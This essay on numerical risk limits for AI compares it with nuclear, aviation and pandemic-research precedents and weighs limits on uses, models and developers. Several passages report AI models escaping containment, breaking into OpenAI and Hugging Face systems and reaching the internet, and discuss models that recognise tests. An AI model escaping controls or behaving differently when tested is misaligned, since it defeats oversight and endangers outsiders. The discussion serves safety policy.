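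Ten weeks later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and cooling water slowly escaped. Operators misread their instruments and switched off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The 1975 study had not predicted this sequence, but it had found small leaks more dangerous than regulators assumed. The study regained credibility, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants that drew on 15 more years of data and found them safer than the 1975 study had. In 1995 the agency decided to use PRA more widely, alongside its older engineering rules. Critics remained, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, which objected that plant risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than experience shows.

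The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its numerical safety goals in 1986, after it had rejected the 1975 estimate of reactor risk and before it fully accepted probabilistic risk assessment. Regulators can therefore set a numerical limit before they have good risk estimates. But the NRC also kept its detailed engineering rules, so this history does not support relying on a number alone for AI.

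Nuclear engineers can also check part of their calculations against experience. At least five power reactors have suffered severe core damage (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, or 2.5 times the American limit of one per 10,000. The worldwide rate overstates the risk at newer American plants, but it suggests that the limit is not far from what reactors can achieve.

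### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers check that an aircraft system fails only once in a billion hours by testing its parts and combining the results, not by watching the whole system for that long. A manufacturer could run 1,000 flight-control computers for 1,000 hours each, see about ten break down, and conclude that the hardware fails about once in 100,000 hours. If an aircraft carries two of these computers and needs only one, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about 1 in 10 billion. This calculation assumes that the computers fail independently, which engineers have good reason to believe if each has its own casing, power supply and electrical shielding.

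Software is different because it does not wear out. A bug is there from the start and causes a failure when a particular input triggers it. If both computers run the same program, that input makes both fail. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) pointed out that the one-in-a-billion requirement for airliners excluded software faults.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program has a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers would have to run it for about 1.1 million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still need 114 years.

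Fixing bugs as they appear does not make software reliable enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. Even if that rate of improvement continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so those that remain rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

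Separate teams can also write the same program and let the versions vote. In the best-known test, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if they had failed independently.

Finding no shared failures would not have shown that the versions fail independently. Suppose that each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and that they fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a better than 90% chance of revealing no shared failure. An analyst who then concluded that the versions were independent would underestimate the risk of a shared failure by a factor of 1,000.

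Aviation regulators therefore ask for careful development of software without requiring proof of its failure rate. They ask for a more demanding process when a failure would be more dangerous. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on some methods of predicting reliability, because nobody could be confident in their results. Careful development probably makes software safer, but it does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

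Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued, however, that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that following a standard without doing so may miss chances to reduce risk. Testing is most promising for systems that receive inputs infrequently. On Butler and Finelli's figures, if a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testers could expect to need about 16 months to show that it met the aviation target. Cheaper computers have since made large simulated tests easier, but the main doubt is whether these tests are realistic and score the program's outputs correctly.

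People who propose aviation's one-in-a-billion figure for AI are using a number that aviation did not apply to its own software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

### Two estimates of a laboratory pandemic

Estimating the risk of pathogen research is difficult because experts can choose very different starting points. After the 2012 experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated the chance that such work would start a pandemic. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they began with records from American high-security laboratories, which showed four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory per year. They then put the chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic at between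 5% and 60%. Multiplying these figures gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year.

They thought a pandemic might kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people. At the higher probability, 0.1% a year, the expected toll is between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015) that the American infections had not involved viruses, and that the record was little guide to the risk at his laboratory in Rotterdam. His staff kept the animals in sealed isolators, wore respirators and were vaccinated against bird flu. They also had access to antiviral drugs and would go into quarantine after an accident. Allowing for these precautions, Fouchier estimated that the work would start a pandemic less than once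 in 33 billion years.

| | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Infections at US high-security laboratories | Precautions at one laboratory |
| Chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths per year if a pandemic would kill 1.4 billion | 140,000 to 1.4 million | Less than 0.05 |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 3 million. A numerical limit would not have resolved the dispute, because each side could have accepted it and kept its opinion of the research. HSE's criterion for industrial sites, extended to 2 million deaths with a slope of −1, allows a chance of 1 in 200 million per year. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate is 20,000 times this limit, while Fouchier's is less than a hundredth of it.

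Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to one with better equipment. The virus might also have been less dangerous than the worst case assumed, since the ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. But his estimate of 33 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe, has the same weakness as the reactor estimates of the 1960s. It multiplies the effects of several precautions, which is valid only if they fail independently.

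Suppose five precautions each fail 1 time in 10. If they fail independently, all five fail 1 time in 100,000. But if 1 accident in 100 bypasses all of them, the true figure is 1,000 times higher. In 2014, for instance, a US government laboratory accidentally contaminated a sample of mild bird flu with a deadly strain and sent it to another laboratory. Respirators and isolators in the first laboratory could not protect people in the second, who did not know what they had received.

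Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate seems closer to the truth because it is based on past accidents, including ones that nobody would have thought to list. It could still be ten or a hundred times too high for a particular laboratory.

### Estimating the risk from AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) includes a workbook that helps assessors trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm. Because data is scarce, assessors choose a broad band for each risk, such as 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, instead of a single probability. They can estimate this band by multiplying the chances that a system has a dangerous ability, that somebody misuses it and that the misuse causes harm. If the last two figures could each be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

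An analyst can estimate how likely a power grid is to fail by looking up how often transformers and other parts fail and combining the figures. This method doesn't work for an AI model, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and further training can change how the whole network behaves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing AI risk to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

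Some researchers fill the gap with expert opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that showed cybersecurity experts a series of increasingly difficult tasks that an AI model could solve. The experts estimated how likely attackers with such a model would be to complete one step of a cyberattack. This links test scores to a probability that researchers can update when a better model appears, although the link still depends on judgment.

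Other researchers have built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that break each attack into steps. Such models are easier to build for cyberattacks, which happen every day, than for a loss of human control over AI, which has no historical record. Ziosi and colleagues' open problems include how to combine test scores, incident reports and data on how people use AI in a single model. They also ask how to add up harms as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, which matters for any limit on a system's total risk.

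Test results are hard to extrapolate if a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose testers run a model 10,000 times and see no dangerous behaviour, but the model identifies 96% of the runs as possible tests. If every run is informative, the testers can be 95% confident that the model behaves dangerously less than 0.03% of the time. If only the other 4% are informative, they have 400 useful runs and, at the same confidence, can rule out only rates above about 0.75%, which is 25 times higher.

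This way of counting is pessimistic, because a model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it otherwise would. A model that is equally suspicious in ordinary use may also behave the same in both settings. But testers would need evidence for one of these claims before they could count all 10,000 runs. Aircraft engineers don't have this problem, because measuring a wing doesn't change how much it bends.

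At the AI Action Summit in 2025, people from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed risk thresholds with AI developers and officials. In its account of the meeting, the OECD warns readers to "beware the analogy". Participants said that limits like the FAA's would be difficult to set for frontier AI because it is new, keeps changing, has many uses and has little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

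That reply is correct, but it supports setting a goal for AI more than relying on estimates. Between 1975 and 1990, nuclear analysts improved their estimates by collecting data on plants that stayed in service for decades. AI developers may replace a model within months, so data on one model may be out of date before anyone has collected enough.

### Stricter limits or no limits

Whether poor risk estimates justify a stricter limit depends on which estimate the regulator compares with the limit. Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. The middle estimate is 1 in a million, but the average is about 1 in 30,000 because the highest possibility contributes almost all of it. If the regulator uses the average, the uncertainty has already raised the estimate to about 34 times the middle one, and tightening the limit as well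 would count the same uncertainty twice. If the developer reports only the middle estimate, the regulator needs a margin for uncertainty.

A very strict limit can also be impossible to apply. If the chance of an error in the analysis means that a risk below 1 in a million can't be shown, as may have been the case for the colliders, no developer can honestly demonstrate a risk of 1 in a billion. The limit would then favour developers who were willing to assume that their safeguards failed independently. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) warns of a similar problem in nuclear power. Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a protection system that failed no more than once in 10 million demands. Twenty years later, the requirement for a proposed reactor was a hundred times stricter, but engineers' ability to check such claims had not improved nearly as much.

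Other people conclude that numerical limits are pointless. Littlewood and Strigini report that some engineers they respect oppose giving probabilities for design faults because these engineers think it wastes resources and invites self-deception. The mid-1960s reactor estimate is an example of what the engineers fear. But they also want better safety practices, and calling one practice better than another means claiming that it makes accidents less likely.

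A limit can also be a sensible aim before anyone can prove that a system meets it. If a critical system on each of 1,000 aircraft fails once in a billion hours, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will fail during 30 years of service. People can debate whether that is safe enough without knowing how to test for such a low failure rate.

Rough estimates are also sometimes good enough. Suppose the limit is 1 in a million per year and experts' estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. The experts disagree by a factor of 1,000, but every estimate is above the limit, so the regulator can refuse approval without deciding who is right. If the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, as they did for the bird flu research, the regulator needs better evidence or a different kind of rule. It is easier to show with rough estimates that a system breaches a limit than that it complies, because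 compliance with a strict limit requires confidence that nobody has overlooked a rare failure.

### Safeguards, thresholds and the burden of proof

The oldest substitute for a numerical limit is a required safeguard. In the late 1940s, a committee under Edward Teller proposed keeping the public at a distance from reactors, in miles, of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. The rule required five miles for a 250-megawatt reactor at Hanford and would require 17 for a large modern reactor, which produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat. The committee did not have to estimate the chance of an accident, but the rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford. Whoever chose the 0.01 also had to decide how much safety was enough.

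Touzet and colleagues reviewed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with requirements that apply regardless of probability. An airliner must be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Inspectors for SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, certify a submarine only on facts they can verify, such as the measured strength of its hull. They do not accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. Engineers still use probabilities to study new hazards, such as fires in lithium-ion batteries.

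Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst AI risks, because they think the probability of those risks must be kept at zero. No safeguard can achieve that. For example, an airliner that can climb on one engine may still crash if it loses both. Required safeguards also protect only against accidents that somebody has thought of, and Touzet and colleagues concede that nobody can write a complete list for AI. General-purpose models have too many uses, they can find ways around rules, and nobody can directly test for a loss of control. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems that developers could prove safe.

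Regulators could already set narrower requirements. For example, a regulator could require that no single employee be able to copy a model's weights, and hire testers to attempt it. The testers would not need to estimate how likely a theft was. They also would not learn how much a thief could do with the model, so such a rule complements a judgment about the total risk but cannot replace it.

Capability thresholds, which developers already use, are a second substitute. But a test may miss some of what a model can do, and users may later improve the model or get around its safeguards. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to allow a safety margin for this, but Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' own policies often leave it out. With a margin, a company would strengthen its security before a model reached the dangerous level. The size of the margin depends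 on how large the test errors are and how much risk the company will accept from an undetected ability.

A regulator could instead place the burden of proof on the developer. Under SUBSAFE, a submarine without the required evidence gets no certificate, no matter who built it or how well. Touzet and colleagues discuss a proposal for AI in which developers would estimate the risk, independent experts would audit the estimate, and regulators would compare it with a limit set in advance. This would give developers a reason to pay for better evidence. At present, a developer may benefit from not knowing the risk, since nobody can show that its model is too dangerous.

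But if the evidence cannot exist, placing the burden of proof on the developer amounts to a ban. Littlewood and Strigini saw three options when no available test can show that software meets its target: deploy it with limited confidence, do not deploy it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least early in its life. They thought the last option would rightly make the choice a political one about acceptable risk, instead of stretching the technical evidence beyond what it could prove.

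A regulator might, for example, openly allow an AI system a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed 50 people, and tighten the limit as it gained experience. That limit is twice as strict as HSE's criterion for an industrial site. A few years of data from many similar systems could reveal whether the figure was badly wrong. The same approach would not work for extinction, because nobody would survive the first failure to tighten the limit.

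## General-purpose technology or hazardous installation

A regulator who plans to tighten a limit with experience still has to decide what the limit applies to. "An AI system" could mean a trained model, everything its developer runs, or a product that a hospital has built on the model. People who compare AI with electricity are usually thinking of its many uses, while people who compare it with a reactor are thinking of a few developers and their largest models.

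### What a limit could cover

| What the limit covers | Similar precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a whole | The national total behind the Dutch limit for industrial sites | Nobody in particular has to comply |
| A company | An airline's operating certificate | The total risk grows as companies enter the market |
| A model | The certificate for a type of aircraft | A developer can split one model into several |
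| A training site | A reactor licence | Copies of the model can leave the site |
| A use | Safety rules for toasters or medical devices | A model can do harm before anyone puts it to use |

Sites and companies are fairly easy to identify, but models are not. Governments often single out the largest models by the computing power used to train them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* explains that computing power is measurable and known before training starts, but is only "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can stay just under the threshold, train more efficiently, or add dangerous abilities cheaply after the main training.

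Chemical regulators use a similar screen. British rules on major accidents apply to a site once it holds 10 tonnes of chlorine, and inspectors then assess how dangerous the site is. The screen works well because chlorine's toxicity doesn't change, but a fixed threshold for computing power becomes less reliable as the same amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year.

### Limits for uses

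The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of the electricity comparison in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Such technologies can transform an economy, but this takes decades because businesses have to turn them into products and people have to learn to work with them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) summarize their argument by saying that a long chain of events separates a more capable model from its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Governments, companies and users therefore have many chances to intervene.

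If that is right, risk limits should apply to each use of a model rather than to the model itself. Suppose a model recommends a dangerous drug dose once in 100,000 answers. In a hospital where pharmacists catch 99% of these mistakes, one answer in 10 million endangers a patient. In a phone app with no pharmacist, one in 100,000 does. The same model is 100 times more dangerous per answer in the app, so no test of the model alone could show whether it met a limit on harm to patients.

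Michael Lind reached a similar conclusion from history in The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025). He imagined a government in 1900 setting up a Department of Electricity to write one code for everything with a battery, a motor or wiring, and thought the job would have been too complex for it. Governments instead added electrical rules to building codes and product standards, so houses and toasters have separate rules. Lind contrasted this with the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to supervise all military and civilian uses of atomic energy. Many analysts blame the commission's centralised authority for the later slowdown in reactor licensing.

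The contrast is less sharp than it looks. The NRC, which licenses reactors, also regulates the small amount of radioactive americium in many household smoke detectors, but Americans can own these detectors without a licence. One regulator can apply different limits to different uses, so Lind's history is a better argument against a single limit than against a single agency.

If limits belong to uses, many of the limits for AI already exist and nobody has to borrow them. If a chemical works handed its controls to an AI system, HSE's criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people would still apply, because it covers the site regardless of who or what runs it. Lind similarly argued that companies should not escape an industry's rules by adopting a new technology. He thought American governments had made this mistake with the internet, when they gave online shops tax advantages and let Uber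 flout taxi licensing laws. On this view, there is no single acceptable level of risk for AI, just as there is none for electric motors, which drive both toothbrushes and trains.

However, limits set separately for each use can miss a shared failure. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than safeguards are improving. If 200 water companies each set a limit for their own pumps but all rely on the same model, one fault could cut off water to 200 towns at once, and none of the companies' limits would cover that event.

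Narayanan and Kapoor propose to address such dangers through resilience, which means preparing to absorb and repair damage instead of trying to predict it all. The water companies could keep manual controls, so that a fault stopped the pumps for an hour rather than a week. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience partly because AI's social effects are hard to foresee. Most observers did not expect the harm that some people suffered from AI companions, and the election manipulation that many had predicted had not happened as of September 2025.

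Resilience can't address extinction, because it depends on people surviving to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor reject scenarios in which AI improves too suddenly for institutions to respond, and they say that drastic precautions would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology. But they describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities for the others. Risk limits mostly concern unlikely outcomes. Regulators limit the risk of accidents at nuclear reactors, even though the median year at a reactor passes without one. Someone could accept their account of the most likely future, think there was a 2% chance of something much worse, and want a limit on that risk.

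An online reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. That may be true, but it doesn't determine where a limit should go, because a technology could make such a change and still do all its damage through particular uses. A better objection is that some of the damage occurs before AI is put to any particular use.

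### Limits for developers

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so limits on products would not have applied to it. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

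Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that testing a model with access to real computer systems is already a kind of deployment. This would save their claim about where risk arises, but it would stretch "deployment" to cover work inside the laboratory. A regulator who accepted that definition would have to inspect the laboratory, as people who compare AI with a hazardous installation want.

A few companies also make most of the important decisions about AI, whereas millions of businesses decide how to use electricity. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the American think tank Center for American Progress, puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead and names five other American and Chinese developers of frontier models. A regulator could visit all eight developers if their governments allowed it, but not every office that uses a chatbot.

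OpenAI takes some precautions that a nuclear engineer would recognise. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to outsiders. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*. A model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust its training methods to prevent harm by themselves. OpenAI trains frontier models offline behind three layers of isolation, and teams of its strongest models keep testing those layers for weaknesses. In August OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

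OpenAI has also built an emergency stop. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and the output also stops if the system itself breaks down. Many nuclear reactors follow the same principle. Electromagnets hold the control rods above the core, so if the power fails, the rods fall in and stop the reaction.

The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act, though, so a faster switch does not shorten the time before that decision. On 20 September a model in training gained limited access to the internet. According to 日本時事新聞, monitoring software flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and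 added two independent barriers.

Like a reactor operator, OpenAI has containment and an emergency stop, but it doesn't state how likely an escape may be before it has to stop training. Its own advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board oversee the decisions, whereas a reactor operator has to satisfy an outside regulator. OpenAI does think structured safety documents should be required before any frontier training by trial and error (*reinforcement learning*) continues. Approval would then apply to the training run rather than to the site or the finished model.

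### Licensing without a published standard

The US government has started to approve individual models, although officially it has no licensing system. On 2 June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised compulsory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The administration approved a wider launch in July.

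The Center for American Progress concluded that the framework was voluntary in name only, since other developers had seen what happened to Anthropic. Two months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, again called the result a de facto licensing system. The government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The framework may also be legally fragile. An article at Just Security, a forum on law and policy, argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that courts would soon block an attempt.

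These events give some support to the comparison with installations, because a government judged that the release of a single model could be worth stopping, which nobody does with a new kind of electric motor. But they set no precedent for a risk limit. An applicant for a reactor licence can read the NRC's rules and safety goals, but nobody outside the American framework knows how much risk it allows, or whether it sets a limit at all. Also, the framework concerns models about to be released, so it might not have applied to the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

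### Three hard cases

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer a site to inspect. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. Legal limits on how the model is used still constrain a hospital that downloads it, because the hospital obeys the law, but they do little to stop a criminal.

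The installation comparison therefore fits only until the developer publishes the model's weights. A yearly limit suits a reactor because a regulator can close it. Suppose a model poses a 1 in a million risk of catastrophe for each year that people use it. If the developer keeps it on its own servers and retires it after two years, the total risk is 2 in a million. If the developer publishes the weights and people run them for ten years, the total risk is 10 in a million, even if nobody removes the safeguards. A limit for publication should cover the whole period in which people might use the model, not one year.

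Any such limit would be hard to impose in the United States. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework does not cover open models, including advanced Chinese ones. Thorlin's *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

Before a public launch, only OpenAI's staff use a new model, and they use it for their ordinary work. The model can already reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI regards the move out of containment as a major change in risk. The people at risk include outsiders who have no contract with OpenAI and may never have heard of the model, like the neighbours of a chemical works. A regulator that looked only at how the model is used would overlook them, because it would see an office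 tool with a few thousand users, and it might apply a lenient workplace limit.

A hazardous installation is a better comparison for AI than a general-purpose technology, but the two differ in how they can be contained. A reactor does its job with the containment closed, whereas a coding assistant has to work on the company's real code to be useful. The nuclear figure for a large release of radioactivity therefore has no obvious counterpart for a model that its operator deliberately gives access to outside systems.

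The electricity comparison works well for a hospital tool that is built on a general model and recommends drug doses. The harm falls on one patient at a time, who also stands to benefit, and the risk depends heavily on the pharmacists. Medical devices and existing care are much closer precedents than reactors.

Even here, a limit on the use is not enough, because a hospital may be slow to notice when an update makes the underlying model worse. Suppose 500 hospitals each ask for 1,000 recommendations a day, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. Each hospital then sees a dangerous answer about every 100 days. If the developer updates the model and dangerous answers become ten times more common, each hospital sees one every ten days and may need weeks to be sure that anything has changed. Across all the hospitals, the number rises from 5 a day to 50, which anyone who pooled the reports would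 notice almost at once. The hospital can be responsible for meeting the medical limit, but the developer should have to announce updates and collect reports of errors.

### Power stations, the grid and appliances

Regulators treat each part of the electricity system differently. A nuclear power station needs a licence, the grid has rules on reliability, and a kettle has to meet a product standard. Regulators could likewise treat the development of frontier models as a hazardous installation, the services that supply those models as a grid, and the tools people build on them as appliances.

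Sitaraman (2026), in *AI as a Public Utility*, asks a similar question about public utility law: which layers of the AI industry need regulation, and which legal tools suit each layer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he sees a future in which intelligence is "a utility like electricity or water". But utility law often deals with fair prices and equal access, so a company could meet those requirements and still run a dangerous laboratory. The EU's AI Act is closer to the mixed approach, with one set of duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and another for developers of general-purpose models.

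The mixed approach has to account for a difference between AI and electricity. A model's dangerous abilities reach the customer along with its useful ones, whereas a reactor's danger stays at the reactor. A kettle's manufacturer can ignore the power station because the current is the same whether it came from uranium or coal. If somebody uses a chatbot to plan an attack, the developer who trained the model, the supplier who provided it and the user all contribute to the harm. With a separate limit for each layer, that attack could be counted three times or not at all. Limits can be set for each use to cover ordinary accidents, such as a wrong dose, but someone has to be responsible for the total risk of catastrophe.

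### Adding up the risk

If a regulator allows each of 20 models a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe per year, the sector's total is 20 in a million, or 1 in 50,000. The table shows how the total changes with the unit the limit applies to, assuming five companies, three versions of each model and 1,000 different uses.

| What may pose a risk of 1 in a million per year | Number | Total risk per year |
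|---|---|---|
| The whole sector | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| Each company | 5 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Each model | 20 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Each version of a model | 60 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| Each use | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

If a catastrophe would kill a million people, the limit in the first row allows one expected death a year and the limit in the last row allows 1,000. So although limits on uses suit the hospital tool, they are the loosest way to limit the risk of a catastrophe unless each limit is far below 1 in a million.

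A limit per model also gives developers a reason to split their models. A developer whose model breached the limit by posing a risk of 3 in a million could replace it with three specialised models, for chemistry, biology and programming, each posing a risk of 1 in a million. All three would comply, but the public would be no safer. A limit per company removes this incentive, although a company could get around it by setting up subsidiaries.

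Adding up the individual models' risks can overstate or understate the total risk. If all 20 models had the same flaw and would fail together, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in a million, not 20 in a million. The sum could be too low if an attacker used one model to find a weakness and another to exploit it, because testers who examined each model alone could judge both safe.

The regulator could instead fix the total at 1 in a million and give each of the 20 models a twentieth of it, or 1 in 20 million. When a twenty-first model arrived, either the total would have to rise by 5% or the other developers would have to make their models safer. Governments that cap pollution deal with newcomers by letting companies trade permits, and a regulator could let developers trade shares of the permitted risk in the same way. But no developer can measure a risk of 1 in 20 million the way a power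 station can measure the sulphur in its smoke.

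## Schemes that classify hazards by several features

A dam and a long-lasting pesticide might each kill 10,000 people in a century. The dam would kill them in one night in one valley, and engineers have a fair idea of how often dams fail. The pesticide would kill a few people at a time on several continents, and it would already be in the soil and the sea by the time doctors noticed. A regulator who sorted hazards only by death toll would treat the two alike, even though the dam needs inspections and evacuation plans and the pesticide needs to be replaced with something safer.

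Using several features at once avoids this mistake, but it takes more decisions. A scheme for classifying hazards has to specify:

- **Criteria:** the features that count, such as the death toll or how long the damage lasts.
- **Scales:** what counts as high or low on each criterion.
- **A combining rule:** how to treat a hazard that is high on one criterion and low on another.
- **A response:** what a regulator should do about the hazards in each class.

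### Priorities for dangerous technologies

*Methods for Analyzing and Comparing Technological Hazards* (Hohenemser, Goble et al., 1986) cites an estimate that unwanted side effects of technology contribute to 17–31% of American deaths. No government could tackle all of those hazards at once. *The nature of technological hazard* (Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic, 1983) offered an orderly way to decide which to manage first. Hohenemser, Kates and Slovic measured each hazard's physical, biological and social features and called the resulting profile its "hazardousness". In pilot experiments, the profile seemed to capture much of what worried laypeople.

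Later, in *Managing Technological Hazards* (1986), the geographer Robert Kates listed the five features that his group thought made a technology extremely hazardous. These were being designed to kill living things (pesticides), staying potent for a long time and causing harm that appears late (asbestos), being able to cause a catastrophe (jumbo jets), doing harm constantly and almost everywhere (motor vehicles), and possibly doing global damage that nobody had yet measured (acid rain).

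Jumbo jets are on this list because a crash, though rare, can kill hundreds of people, and motor vehicles are on it because they kill a few people at a time, every day. So even if everyone agreed that AI was extremely hazardous, they would still have to say how it is hazardous before choosing a precedent.

Kates added that a very hazardous technology is not necessarily unpredictable. Surprises may instead come from the kind of system that the sociologist Charles Perrow described, which is complex, could cause a catastrophe, and has parts so tightly linked that one failure starts a process nobody can stop. A later German scheme gives uncertainty a larger role.

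### Six classes named after Greek myths

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, a scientific body that advises the German government, wanted to know how to manage each risk, as well as which risks deserved attention. In its annual report for 1998 it sorted 21 global risks into classes. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, explain the scheme, which they had largely developed for the council. It has eight criteria:

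- how much damage the hazard could do
- how likely the damage is
- how uncertain those estimates are
- how widely the damage would spread
- how long it would last
- whether anyone could reverse it
- how long it would take to appear
- how much conflict and protest the risk provokes, which they call *mobilisation*

Involuntary exposure and unfairness both matter for AI, but the scheme has no separate criterion for either. It counts an unfair split between those who benefit and those who bear the risk only under mobilisation, as something people may perceive and resent. A risk imposed on people who had never heard of it could therefore score low however unfair it was. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) lists unfairness as a separate criterion.

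Even if each of the eight criteria could only be high or low, there would be 256 combinations. Klinke and Renn reduced them to six classes, named after figures from Greek legend, by grouping hazards that are extreme in similar ways. Damocles, who dined beneath a sword hung by a thread, stands for disasters that are unlikely but could happen at any moment. The one-eyed Cyclops stands for disasters whose severity analysts can estimate but whose likelihood they can't. The Pythia class, named after an oracle who gave ambiguous answers, covers risks where both are uncertain. Pandora's box released evils that nobody could put back, and her class covers irreversible harm. Cassandra's class covers dangers that people ignore despite accurate warnings, as the Trojans ignored hers. Medusa, whose appearance turned people to stone, stands for risks that frighten the public much more than they worry experts.

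| Class | Probability | Damage | Other extreme feature | Example | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | – | Nuclear power plants | Risk-based |
| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | – | Earthquakes | Risk-based |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | – | Sudden, self-reinforcing global warming | Precautionary |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain | Widespread, lasting and irreversible | Persistent organic pollutants | Precautionary |
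| Cassandra | High | High | Long delay | Loss of biodiversity | Discursive |
| Medusa | Low | Low | Public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Discursive |

A *risk-based* strategy, which Klinke and Renn also call science-based, starts from what experts can estimate. For a Damocles risk, the priority is to reduce the damage an accident could do. For a Cyclops risk, the priority is to find out the probability, and strict liability and compulsory insurance give operators a reason to be careful.

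Under a *precautionary* strategy, regulators restrict a hazard before anyone can measure it well. They might limit where and when people can use a Pythia technology. For Pandora risks, they should first look for substitutes, then limit or ban the original.

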